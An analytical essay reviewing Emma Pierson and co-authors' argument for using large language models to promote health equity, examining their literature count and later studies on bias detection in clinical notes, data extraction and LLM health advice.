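# Emma Pierson and co-authors on using large language models to promote equity

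## What the paper argues and how it counted the research

In December 2023 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and fourteen co-authors posted a preprint about large language models and inequality. A large language model (LLM) is a system that learns from huge amounts of text to read, classify and write language; ChatGPT runs on one. Most researchers who wrote about LLMs and inequality were asking how the models might worsen it, and Pierson and her co-authors wanted more of them to ask how the models could reduce it. They called the preprint *Use large language models to promote equity*, but arXiv now lists it as *Using large language models to promote health equity* (2023), the title of a shorter version, limited to health, that the journal NEJM AI published in 2025.

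Equity here means fairness in opportunities and outcomes between social groups, and health equity means the same for health and care. *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (2024), a study of how models write about different groups, distinguishes equity from equality. Equality gives everyone the same treatment and resources, while equity also takes account of past and systemic disadvantage and aims at fair outcomes. A model can therefore treat every user identically and still leave the gap between them unchanged.

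Pierson shares first authorship with Divya Shanmugam, Rajiv Movva and Jon Kleinberg, all computer scientists. Of the other eleven, Sendhil Mullainathan is an economist, Ziad Obermeyer and Judy Wawira Gichoya are physicians, Karen Levy works on law and technology, and Kadija Ferryman on the ethics of health data. Monica Agrawal, Mark Dredze, Dan Jurafsky, Pang Wei Koh, Harini Suresh and Keyon Vafa work on language processing and machine learning.

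### The choice of problem

The argument starts from the order in which people make decisions about an AI system. They choose a problem first, then decide on the data, model, tests and release, and each choice affects who gains. Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to promote health equity*, call the choice of problem fundamental and place it very early in the sequence. Much fairness work happens later, when researchers take a system whose purpose is already settled, look for differences in how it treats groups, and try to shrink them.

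Work at that stage can't change a tool's purpose. Suppose a property company uses an LLM to draft eviction notices. Its engineers can test the system until the letters to Black and white tenants are equally accurate and polite, but it still makes evicting people cheaper. (The example is not the authors' own. Their 2025 article mentions uses that "intrinsically entrench power" without naming any.) The authors conclude that if researchers only make such tools somewhat fairer, they miss the chance to steer LLMs toward uses that help underserved people. Researchers should therefore look for those uses from the outset while continuing to reduce bias.

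According to Pierson and her co-authors, past research on health equity shows that the needs of underserved populations get too little funding and are overlooked unless somebody deliberately looks for uses that promote equity. They cite a 2021 review of ethics in medical machine learning, which Pierson and Ferryman helped to write. They also think LLMs have improved so fast that many uses involving language have only just become possible, and nobody has fully explored them. The 2025 article proposes three such uses: finding human bias in text, building datasets about inequality, and widening access to health information.

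Pierson and her co-authors call the discussion of LLMs' harms vital and say that others have documented the models' biases extensively. They describe the search for good uses as "equally vital, and much less discussed".

The argument requires, among other things, that choosing a tool's purpose well can do more than refining the tool later. That's easy to accept for eviction notices but less obvious for LLMs in general, because a company trains the model first and thousands of other people then choose problems for it. A researcher who removes a stereotype from the underlying model improves both the eviction letters and the free clinic's chatbot.

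Jin, Chauhan and colleagues (2021), in *How Good Is NLP?*, had already put the question in a form that makes this trade-off visible. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) They ask which technology a team with given skills should work on to do the most social good. For a finished product, they multiply the scale of its use in each area of life by its impact there, and add up the results. For research further from the market, the impact of a technology *t* is

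I(t) = Σ p(x) · c(x, t) · I(x)

The sum runs over all the finished products *x* that derive from *t*. Here p(x) is the probability that someone succeeds in building *x*, c(x, t) is how much *t* contributed to it, and I(x) is the impact of *x*. A good method for removing bias scores well because it contributes a little to very many products. A chatbot for one neglected group of patients is a single product, but the team that builds it contributes nearly everything. Nobody has the numbers needed to tell which of the two scores higher. Jin and colleagues offer the formula as a way of thinking and leave it to others to measure its terms.

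They also use a rule of thumb from research on how to spend money on good causes: effort goes furthest on problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Equitable uses of LLMs fit this rule well. Few people will dispute that inequality is important. Whether the problem is tractable depends on how well LLMs perform in each proposed use, and on whether their own biases cancel the gain. To assess neglect, Pierson and her co-authors counted the existing research.

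### The literature count

Pierson and colleagues began with the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, a large open collection of scientific papers. They selected 27,019 papers from January 2018 to October 2023 whose title or abstract contained a term for language models. The terms came from an earlier survey, *Topics, Authors, and Networks in Large Language Model Research*, by Movva, Balachandar, Pierson and others at Cornell Tech (2023). They include general terms such as "language model" and "foundation model", and names such as GPT-4, ChatGPT and LLaMA. Pierson and colleagues dropped BERT, an early language model from Google, because it brought up too many irrelevant papers.

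Of the 27,019 papers, 2,016 also contained at least one of seven words: fairness, bias, equity, equitable, ethical, justice, and disparities. The authors drew 100 of these papers at random. Three authors then independently read each paper's title and abstract and answered two questions about it.

An annotator first decided whether each paper was about equity, meaning that equity was a substantial part of its motivation and method. Many weren't, because terms like "bias" also have technical uses. "Inductive bias", for instance, refers to the assumptions a learning algorithm brings to its data. If a paper was about equity, the annotator then decided whether it was harm-focused (it identifies or reduces biases and other inequities that LLMs may cause) or opportunity-focused (it applies an LLM, broadly construed, to increase equity). A test of how readily a model produces stereotypes is harm-focused.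 As an example of opportunity-focused work, Pierson and co-authors cite a project that designed language tools with activists who track gender-based violence. Suresh and Movva worked on that project.

At least one annotator judged 40 of the 100 papers to be about equity, and at least one judged 6 of those 40 (15%) to be opportunity-focused. By majority vote, 33 papers were about equity, and 5 of those (15%) were opportunity-focused.

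The authors report how well the annotators agreed as a Fleiss kappa, a statistic for three or more raters. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, the guide they cite, explains why plain percentages won't do: as the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out, people who are merely guessing will still agree some of the time. If P is the share of judgments on which pairs of raters agree, and Pe is the share they would agree on by chance, then

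kappa = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The three annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 on whether a paper was about equity and 0.68 on the opportunity label, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each annotator marked 37 of the 100 papers as being about equity, two people marking that many at random would agree on about 53% of the papers (0.37² + 0.63²). Under that assumption, a kappa of 0.79 means that pairs of annotators agreed on about 90% of them.

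The authors call this "substantial" agreement, the term on Landis and Koch's older scale. McHugh's own scale is stricter, and on it any kappa from 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate". *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how consistently clinicians read blood-flow scans, gives both scales. Moderate agreement is still respectable for a judgment made from an abstract. The three annotators were hardly neutral, since they all co-wrote the article, which argues that opportunities get too little attention. But their rules favored finding opportunities, because they read the category broadly and a single vote was enough in the main count.

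### How far the count can be trusted

The result is based on 40 papers. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard error range for a proportion from a small sample, is about 7% to 29% for 6 out of 40 and about 7% to 31% for 5 out of 33. Even near the top of these ranges, harm-focused papers would outnumber the others by more than two to one, so sampling error is very unlikely to have reversed the result. But the paper also refers to an "overwhelming majority", which would be an exaggeration if the true share of other papers were 29%.

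The error bars account only for random sampling error, and the bigger concern is which papers the keyword search could find. The seven keywords include "bias" and "fairness", which people use when they write about a model's flaws. Someone who builds a pregnancy advice line for women far from a clinic is more likely to write about "access" or "underserved" communities, and neither term is on the list. Leaving out "BERT" as a search term may have had a similar effect, since the search would have missed a paper that used BERT to find prejudice in medical notes but didn't mention "language model" in its abstract. The search must also have missed some work on harms, such as papers on "toxicity" or "stereotypes" that use none of the seven keywords. Still, the sample probably underrepresents opportunity-focused papers, though nobody knows by how much. A second sample with a longer keyword list would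 help estimate the gap and take little work.

The 2025 article opens with the claim that discussion of LLMs and health equity has been largely cautionary, and the authors cite the count in support. But the count covers LLM papers on every subject, not just health, and the authors don't report how many of the 40 were related to medicine.

Health research may well look different. LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Good Intentions Beyond ACL*, drew on the same Semantic Scholar corpus and used a trained classifier to find language-processing papers that address social good. It identified 14,021 of 26,734 papers (52%) in health and medical venues, compared with 17.4% of papers since 2020 in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's own conferences. The 52% is not a count of opportunities, however. The classifier is based on the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, which include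 good health, so a paper in a medical journal qualifies rather easily. One of the papers that LeFevre and colleagues use to illustrate the method is about detecting unfair shortcuts in medical AI, which is research on harms.

Other surveys run into the same difficulty. *NLP for Social Good* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to sort 47,078 ACL Anthology papers from 2019 to 2024 into nine areas of social concern. "AI Harms" and "Inclusion & Inequalities" were the most common, while poverty got little attention. The inclusion category doesn't separate work on bias from work that improves accessibility or gives marginalized people a voice, so the ranking only loosely matches Pierson's picture of a field preoccupied with what its models do wrong. The LLM also applied its labels broadly, finding a social concern in 76.5% of the papers, while the classifier used by LeFevre and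 colleagues found social good in 17.4% of papers in the same archive. The years and categories differ somewhat, but a gap that large suggests that counts in this kind of research depend heavily on the labeling rule.

The field seems to have changed since October 2023, and it was already changing while the authors were counting. Movva and colleagues found that papers on LLM applications of all kinds, not specifically those related to equity, rose from 0.9% of LLM research in 2018–2022 to 7% in the first eight months of 2023. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of LLMs, shows that bias and fairness made up a smaller share of that research after mid-2023, as other concerns emerged and the number of papers grew rapidly. The number of papers on bias and fairness may still have risen, and the survey doesn't cover beneficial uses.

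*Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a narrative review, has a version of the keyword problem, because its selection may have favored studies explicitly about equity over technical studies and fast-moving work on generative AI. It also found few studies that had directly measured whether a disparity shrank, which is a different and perhaps more serious kind of neglect.

None of these surveys repeats the division into harms and opportunities, so they can't confirm or update the 15% figure. The count is decent evidence that, up to late 2023, research framed in terms of equity was mostly about harms. It is weaker evidence about health, and it is out of date as a description of the field in 2026.

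The count also doesn't show what the right share would be. If most of the proposed uses didn't yet work in 2023, a field that spent most of its effort on faults had its priorities about right. Counting papers can test the claim that these uses are "much less discussed", but not the claim that they are "equally vital", which depends on whether they actually help anyone.

### From the preprint to the journal article

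The authors posted the preprint on 22 December 2023. The manuscript of the health version is dated 25 October 2024, and they uploaded a revision under the new title on 6 January 2025.

The 2025 article keeps the core of the preprint's argument almost word for word. The biggest cut was the preprint's fourth use for LLMs, in matching systems, which connect people to limited places or resources such as clinical trials, jobs or housing. Pierson and her co-authors had also raised the idea of using LLMs to rewrite clinical notes, whose wording can doubt, blame or demean the patient, but the article covers only detecting such language. It also drops most of the examples from outside health, though it still includes some topics beyond the clinic, counting gender-based violence as a public health threat and mentioning journalists who compile databases of laws restricting reproductive care.

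The authors also changed their tone. In the abstract of the 2023 preprint, they wrote that it was not enough to "play defense" against the models' biases and that researchers must also "go on offense". In the 2025 article they drop the sporting language and write that the new uses "complement ongoing efforts to mitigate biases". They also changed their description of fairness work, from making LLMs "marginally" fairer to making them "somewhat" fairer. They give no reasons for any of these changes.

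The proposal is narrower without matching systems. The three remaining uses all involve finding information, organizing it, or getting it to people who lack it. Matching was the only one of the four in which an LLM would have helped decide who gets something scarce. Readers who come to the paper through arXiv may miss the change, because the authors replaced the title and the text but left the old abstract, which still mentions four research directions although the article contains three.

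## Using language models to find bias and build data on inequality

Two of the uses that Pierson and her co-authors propose for LLMs involve analyzing existing text. One is to search documents such as medical notes for human prejudice. The other is to extract facts from documents so that researchers can count them and compare groups.

### From a medical note to a measure of bias

Doctors describe Black patients as "difficult" more often than white patients, according to a 2022 study that Pierson and her co-authors cite. The word stays in the record, where it can influence the next doctor who reads it. Researchers measure this kind of bias by splitting doctors' notes into sentences or short passages and labeling each one, for instance as neutral or as stigmatizing, which means doubting, blaming or demeaning the patient. They then calculate a score for each patient, such as the share of stigmatizing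 sentences, and compare the scores of different groups.

Researchers have often labeled text by searching for particular words. In *Use large language models to promote equity*, Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) argue that LLMs can label it more precisely because they pick up tone, sentiment and stereotypes. For example, a keyword search for "difficult" can't distinguish a "difficult historian", a doctor's complaint about a patient who gives a poor account of their illness, from a "difficult extraction", a hard birth.

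Pierson and her co-authors would apply the same method to medical textbooks, trial transcripts and letters of recommendation. They treat all such text as an "artifact" of a biased society, an idea they take from a 2023 article by Ferryman and two colleagues. On this view, biased records are worth reading as evidence of how people behaved, though people who build medical AI usually want to keep them away from their models. The authors also repeat a call for researchers to "study up", which means examining the people and institutions with power over disadvantaged people, in this case the doctor who wrote the note. Research on inequality often examines the disadvantaged people instead.

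An obvious objection is that LLMs are biased too. In the preprint, the authors reply that LLMs are still useful for diagnosing human bias because they capture subtleties of language much better than keyword searches do. *Using large language models to promote health equity* instead cites past work in which language models were useful diagnostics. Neither reply fully answers the objection. An LLM can label text more accurately than a keyword search overall and still make more mistakes about one group of patients than another, which can distort comparisons between the groups.

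### How well the labeling works

Researchers usually grade this kind of labeling with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were correctly flagged, and recall is the share of passages that should have been flagged that actually were.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect score is 1. Where there are several labels, the studies below calculate F1 for each and take the average.

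*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM with a keyword search for finding stigmatizing language about drug and alcohol use in intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital. The keyword search scored 0.68. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 0.89 when the researchers put guidelines on stigmatizing language in the prompt, and 0.97 after fine-tuning (further training on labeled examples). The gap was wider on a set of notes that all contained a suspect word, sometimes used harmlessly, as when a doctor mentions a "junky" cough. On those notes, the keyword search scored 0.34 and the fine-tuned model 0.90.

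The fine-tuned model's advantage over the keyword search shrank on 288,130 notes from a hospital system in Wisconsin, where fewer than 1% of notes were stigmatizing. The model scored 0.76 and the keyword search 0.70. The 0.76 overstates how well the model identified stigmatizing notes, because it averages the score for those notes with the score for clean ones, which is close to 1 when nearly every note is clean. The score for stigmatizing notes alone must be about 0.52. That score and the model's results on a balanced sample from the same hospital system imply that roughly two out of three notes it flagged were false alarms.

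Sethi and colleagues' labeling method also limits what they could learn. They found candidate notes with a keyword search and counted notes without any listed word as unbiased, so a model that flagged a subtler insult was marked wrong. An addiction specialist later reviewed these apparent false alarms and agreed with the model in 10 of 93 cases for the fine-tuned version and 22 of 186 for the prompted one. The study is good evidence that LLMs can identify harmless uses of suspect words, but weak evidence that they can find bias that isn't already on a list.

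Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) tested more models in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*. They searched obstetricians' notes at Mount Sinai in New York for 55 listed words and took short excerpts around the 42 they found. Three clinicians shared the labeling of the excerpts as stigmatizing, privileging (favorable to the patient) or neutral. The researchers then gave the task to Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. With zero-shot prompting (instructions but no worked examples), it scored 0.34, compared with about 0.32 for random guessing. When the prompt also named the keyword, the score rose to 0.78.

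That jump may be due more to the question than to the model's understanding. The clinicians were judging a highlighted word, which the prompt didn't identify at first.

The best result came from GatorTron, a model with only 345 million parameters, trained on clinical text. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.96 on the New York notes but 0.66 on notes from a Boston hospital, a fall of 31%. (The paper gives 44%, which doesn't match a fall from 0.96.) Llama 3.3 with the keyword scored 0.60 on the Boston notes, so fine-tuning had lost most of its benefit. Landi and colleagues mainly blame the change of medical specialty, but the hospital also changed, and they can't separate the two effects with their data. Either way, someone using one labeler to compare two hospitals could easily mistake its errors for a difference between their doctors.

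### Bias or symptoms?

*Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2025) used the method to compare patients. In the United States, doctors diagnose schizophrenia two to four times as often in Black patients as in white patients, and many researchers suspect bias is part of the reason. Valentine and colleagues studied 29,005 people who came to an emergency department and received a psychiatric diagnosis, 8,114 of them for schizophrenia or a related disorder. They asked Mistral 7B, a small open LLM, to imagine being the patient and label each sentence of the psychiatrist's note as negative, neutral or positive. They then divided the number of negative sentences by the total to get a negative sentence ratio.

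The ratio averaged 0.28 for patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis and 0.22 for the others. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, neighborhood income and history of trauma or drug use, a higher ratio was still associated with higher odds of the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.34, where 1 would mean no association). Black patients had higher odds of the diagnosis than white patients (odds ratio 1.10) when the statistical model left out the ratio, but this association was no longer statistically significant once the ratio was included.

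Valentine and colleagues take this as a sign that the ratio captures exposure to bias that a cruder analysis would attribute to race. This interpretation calls for caution, because adding the ratio only raised the share of variation that the model explained from 19% to 20%. They also allowed the ratio's effect to differ by race, so the race term in the fuller model describes patients at one reference level of the ratio and isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. And Black patients had a higher share of negative sentences because they had fewer sentences of any kind (27.1 on average), not because they had more negative ones.

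The harder problem is that a negative sentence may accurately describe illness rather than reflect bias. A psychiatrist who writes that a patient was shouting at voices is recording a symptom of schizophrenia, though the patient might well feel bad reading it. Sicker patients would then have more negative notes and more schizophrenia diagnoses even if every psychiatrist were fair. The psychiatrist who makes the diagnosis also typically writes the note during the same visit, so the diagnosis may shape the wording.

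Valentine and colleagues reply that Mistral refused to label the most explicit sentences, such as descriptions of assault or self-harm, so the most severe symptoms may be missing from the data. This reply is weak because fewer than 1% of sentences came back without a label, most of those were unusable text rather than refusals, and the researchers ran the refused ones again. They also propose a better test, extracting each patient's symptoms from the notes and controlling for them. Until somebody does that, the ratio measures how negative a note is, and nobody knows how much of the negativity is bias.

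Labeling errors add to the uncertainty. In a hand check of 90 sentences, Mistral's negative label had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.70. Errors at that rate are tolerable if they are equally common across groups, but can create a disparity if they aren't.

Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about white patients and 1,000 about Black patients, and 200 in each set are truly negative. The model finds 140 of the 200 in each set. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 800 sentences about white patients (40) and 10% of those about Black patients (80). It therefore labels 18% of the sentences about white patients negative and 22% of those about Black patients, although the doctors wrote negatively about both groups equally often. For white patients, the precision and recall in this example are the ones Valentine and colleagues measured.

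Errors can also hide a real gap. If 240 of the 1,000 sentences about Black patients were truly negative, the true rate would be 24%. But if the model flagged only 142 of those and wrongly flagged 38 of the other 760 (5%), the measured rate would be 18% for both groups.

A researcher who knows the error rates for each group can undo the damage. If q is the share of sentences that the model flags, r its recall and f the share of harmless sentences that it wrongly flags, the true share is

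(q − f) / (r − f)

In the first example, this gives 20% for both groups (0.13/0.65 for white patients and 0.12/0.60 for Black patients). But someone has to hand-label enough sentences from each group to estimate r and f. Ninety sentences across six racial and ethnic categories are far too few, especially since the average ratio differed only slightly between them. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) takes a more careful approach, combining LLM labels with human checks and a statistical adjustment to estimate how often one British police force deals with homelessness, mental illness and addiction.

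### Rewriting the notes

The 2023 preprint also proposed that LLMs could suggest less biased wording for clinical notes, so that the original wording wouldn't harm later care. Pierson and colleagues later dropped this idea, but Dredze, one of the co-authors, has since helped test a similar one.

In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues wrote a neutral case description for each of four stigmatized conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then made versions with 1 to 21 stigmatizing phrases. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in a neutral version "is insisting" that he does in a stigmatizing one. Nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the cases and chose between treatments, which the researchers scored from 0 (most dismissive) to 100 (most comprehensive).

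All nine models tended to choose less treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language. One such sentence was enough to shift decisions, and more sentences shifted them further. This language had a much larger effect than the patient's stated race, gender or age. Testing a medical AI by changing only the patient's race can therefore miss bias that comes from a doctor's prejudiced wording in the notes.

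Huang and colleagues intended to change only the tone, but one stigmatizing phrase says that the patient "frequently overuses oxycodone", while its neutral counterpart says he "sometimes requires more" than prescribed. A doctor could reasonably respond to that factual difference. The effect of "insisting" is harder to explain this way.

The researchers then tried two remedies on the model most affected in each condition. Letting the model reason for longer reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Having the model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding worked less well, even though the instructions defined each kind of stigmatizing language. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models respond to stigma they can't reliably identify.

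This counts against the idea that a general-purpose LLM can clean up notes unsupervised. But the preprint only said that LLMs could suggest changes, and a doctor who remembers the patient could accept or reject them. Huang and colleagues also tested only the worst-affected models, and had each one correct its own reading. A fine-tuned detector like the one Sethi and colleagues built might do better as an alert while the doctor is still writing. None of these researchers tested whether such alerts change what doctors write or how patients fare.

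### From documents to data

In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview with the fellowship program that supports her, Pierson recalls that she and her colleagues collected records of 100 million police stops and found evidence of discrimination. The study eventually influenced policing policy in major American cities.

Most information about inequality is in text such as clinical notes, news reports and legal documents. People have to read it and enter the facts into fixed fields, such as whether a patient has stable housing, so that researchers can compare groups. Pierson and her fourteen co-authors argue that LLMs can fill in the fields with far less labor. They cite a 2022 paper by one of their group, Agrawal, and others, which presented LLMs as "few-shot clinical information extractors", meaning that they need only a handful of examples. Earlier systems often needed custom engineering,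 so Pierson and her co-authors expect LLMs to let a wider range of people lead such projects.

Pierson and her co-authors also want the people who already do this work to help design the tools. As an example to follow, they cite a project that Suresh and Movva worked on with activists who record killings of women. Choosing the database's fields is partly political, because someone has to decide what makes a killing gender-based, and the database can only be used to count what its designers thought to include.

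Recent measurements support the claim about labor. In *SynthEHR-eviction*, a project to find evictions in medical notes, GPT-4o with an optimized prompt scored 87.8%, nearly as high as the best fine-tuned models at 88.8%. The gap is much smaller than in the bias studies, perhaps because an eviction is less open to interpretation than a disrespectful tone.

In *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants*, Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues (2025) used raw notes to measure a disparity. Before a hospital puts someone on the waiting list for a liver, a social worker assesses factors such as whether the patient has a caregiver, a stable home or a drinking problem. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo turn these assessments into 23 fields for patients at the University of California, San Francisco. On 101 notes that experts had also labeled, the model's average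 accuracy was 86%, ranging from 70% for how well patients understood their illness to 98% for unstable housing.

They then split the difference in listing rates between groups into a part that measured factors account for and a remainder:

gap = Σ β(k) · [difference between the groups in the average of factor k] + unexplained part

Here β(k) is the association between factor k and the chance of being listed. Asian patients were listed more often than average. Social and psychological factors alone accounted for 42.6% of that gap, and measures of liver health accounted for 36.8%. Patients whose race was unknown or undisclosed were listed much less often than average, and all the measured factors together accounted for only 10.8% of that gap.

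In this method, a field can explain part of a gap without justifying it. If a hospital turns down people who have no caregiver, the caregiver field will explain part of a gap whether or not the rule is fair. Some fields also record opinions, such as whether the social worker suspected the patient of dishonesty. If that suspicion was prejudiced, an LLM that copies it accurately is scored as correct, and the prejudice appears in the dataset as a fact about the patient. Extraction therefore needs the kind of bias detection that Pierson and co-authors propose alongside it.

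Clinical notes also leave things out. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared what a system extracted from notes with what 414 patients in Florida reported in a confidential survey. The system uses fine-tuned models such as GatorTron rather than a chatbot-style LLM, and it had scored above 0.90 on expert-labeled notes. It identified none of the 22 patients who reported unstable housing, none of the 53 who lacked reliable transportation, and only 16% of those who had trouble affording basics. Its accuracy on housing was still 95% because most patients had stable housing and it never flagged anyone, so high accuracy on a rare problem can mean little.

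A better model might not have helped much. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 60 of the misses, they could clearly attribute only four to the software. Some patients had told the hospital one thing and the survey another, and many of the notes were too short to judge. Even the hospital's questionnaire identified only 3 of the 22 patients with unstable housing. Still, notes contain far more social information than the official codes hospitals use for it. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, extraction from notes found at least one piece of social information for 95.8% of patients, while codes did so for 2.8%. Notes can show that a patient has a problem, but patients may also have problems that their notes don't mention. If doctors ask some groups about housing more than others, the resulting dataset will misstate the gap between them.

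The largest example outside medicine is the Police Records Access Project in California, where a 2018 law opened many files on police violence and misconduct to the public. A coalition of journalists, lawyers and data scientists requested records from nearly 700 agencies and in August 2025 opened a searchable database of some 1.5 million pages. *A New Database on Police Use of Force and Misconduct in California* (Price, 2025) takes the page count from UC Berkeley's announcement. *Millions of Pages of Police Use-of-Force Files Available through New Searchable Database*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a coalition member, describes how the team used LLMs to extract key facts, group loose documents into cases, and add fields such as dates and types of incident. The team then compared the cases with state databases to find which records agencies had failed to send.

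This is studying up in practice, since the records are the police's own. One early pattern is that people died after officers used force, but their deaths were officially attributed to causes such as "acute drug toxicity". The team checked samples by hand and required high precision before publishing a field, because a false accusation would do serious harm. That's sensible for a public search tool, but researchers studying disparities would also need to know how many cases the extraction missed, and whether it missed more of them for some groups. The project also qualifies the hope that LLMs will let almost anyone build such datasets, because it depended on donated computing from Microsoft, and HRDAG says accountability groups can't yet afford to do without such help.

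Pierson set out to build databases of this kind herself. According to the AI2050 interview, her fellowship project, which began with a 2023 award, uses LLMs to create structured databases on health equity. AI2050's profile of her, *Emma Pierson*, lists three results, none of which is a database: the interview, a paper on how adjusting for race can correct for worse data about some patients, and a paper comparing how LLMs and people judge the safety of conversations.

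## Using language models to widen access to health information and clinical trials

Two of the uses that Pierson and her co-authors proposed in 2023 would help people directly, by giving patients health information and by matching people to limited places, such as those in clinical trials. The other two, finding bias and building datasets, help people only if somebody later acts on the results.

Pierson and colleagues propose chatbots that answer medical questions for people who can't easily reach or afford a doctor. For people who do get care, LLMs could turn notes, test reports and treatment plans into plain language. The researchers want these tools to work well in many languages, and they see similar uses outside health, such as a chatbot that explains which government benefits someone can claim. Earlier medical chatbots struggled with medical terms and with tailoring advice to the person,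 and the researchers think LLMs are much better at both. They also say that LLMs can't replace clinicians and should supplement existing efforts to improve access to care.

Such a tool can reduce inequality only if its answers are correct, patients can get and use them, and underserved groups gain at least as much as everyone else. A chatbot that gives excellent advice could still widen the gap if people who already have good doctors benefit most.

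### Are the answers right?

Recent models answer many questions well but still make dangerous mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI, with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, and major safety errors were most common in acute and high-risk cases.

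Patients may also describe an illness differently from the people who write test questions. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, took 1,000 cases from medical licensing questions and had a Gemini model retell each in the voice of a clinician, a patient under financial and work strain, and a patient who talks about illness through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% correct on the clinical version, 54.6% on the financial one and 53.1% on the cultural one.

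In one case, the clinical version read "no hallucinations", while the patient in the cultural version said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models chose the right form of dementia when given the clinical version, but eight chose a form known for visual hallucinations when given the cultural version.

The retellings weren't real patients' words, and the two patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical one and often added details such as home remedies. The gap survived several checks for these differences, but Singh and colleagues don't claim that voice alone causes it. The models were also small (3 to 24 billion parameters) and date from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for the much larger models behind the leading chatbots. A simple remedy halved the gap: each model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical summary, then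 answered from the summary alone. (Rewriting did less for Huang and colleagues, who were trying to remove the effect of stigmatizing language in doctors' notes.)

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied advice given to real users. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated chat histories containing 15,555 health conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Another LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7, and each conversation received its lowest response score. Between 21% and 26% of conversations, depending on the country, scored 3 or below, which the researchers call high-risk.

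Some users had revealed relevant facts about themselves in earlier conversations. When the judge also had those facts, it rated as high-risk about a quarter of the conversations it had previously rated safe. Advice to fast, for instance, is harmless for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer.

One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations. In 56 of them, ChatGPT either gave advice beyond its competence without referring the user to a professional, or played down how serious or urgent the problem was. These users were getting a substitute for a clinician, which Pierson and her co-authors warn against.

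The high-risk share rose in all four countries with each generation, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though the sample for that model was small. Part of the rise may come from the scoring. If each response independently has a 5% chance of being risky, the chance that a conversation contains a risky response is 14% with three responses and 26% with six. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may keep people talking for longer, which would raise the rate even if each response were as safe as before. They couldn't observe what happened to the users' health. For someone with no doctor nearby, the alternative to ChatGPT may have been worse advice or none.

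A different risk with plain-language versions of medical notes is that a patient can't easily tell when a fluent text has changed the facts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test in which GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors, 42% contained invented information, and 47% left out something clinically relevant. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and writing a summary is harder than rewording one, but a plain-language tool would still need checking for the same faults.

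### Can patients get the answers and use them?

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized Oxford study of 1,298 UK adults. Participants read descriptions of common medical problems and imagined being the patient. They then listed possible conditions and chose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different LLM from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service (NHS) site.

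When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

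Information got lost in both directions between the users and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

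The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, one got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The participants weren't ill, and a sick person can notice symptoms that aren't in a script and has more reason to keep asking. The control group also had the NHS website, a free and reliable source that many people have no equivalent of. The study is therefore strong evidence that 2024 models didn't improve on good public information, but much weaker evidence about people who lack it. Newer models may be better at drawing out the facts. But Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people would do, so higher test scores alone can't show whether people would do better with newer models.

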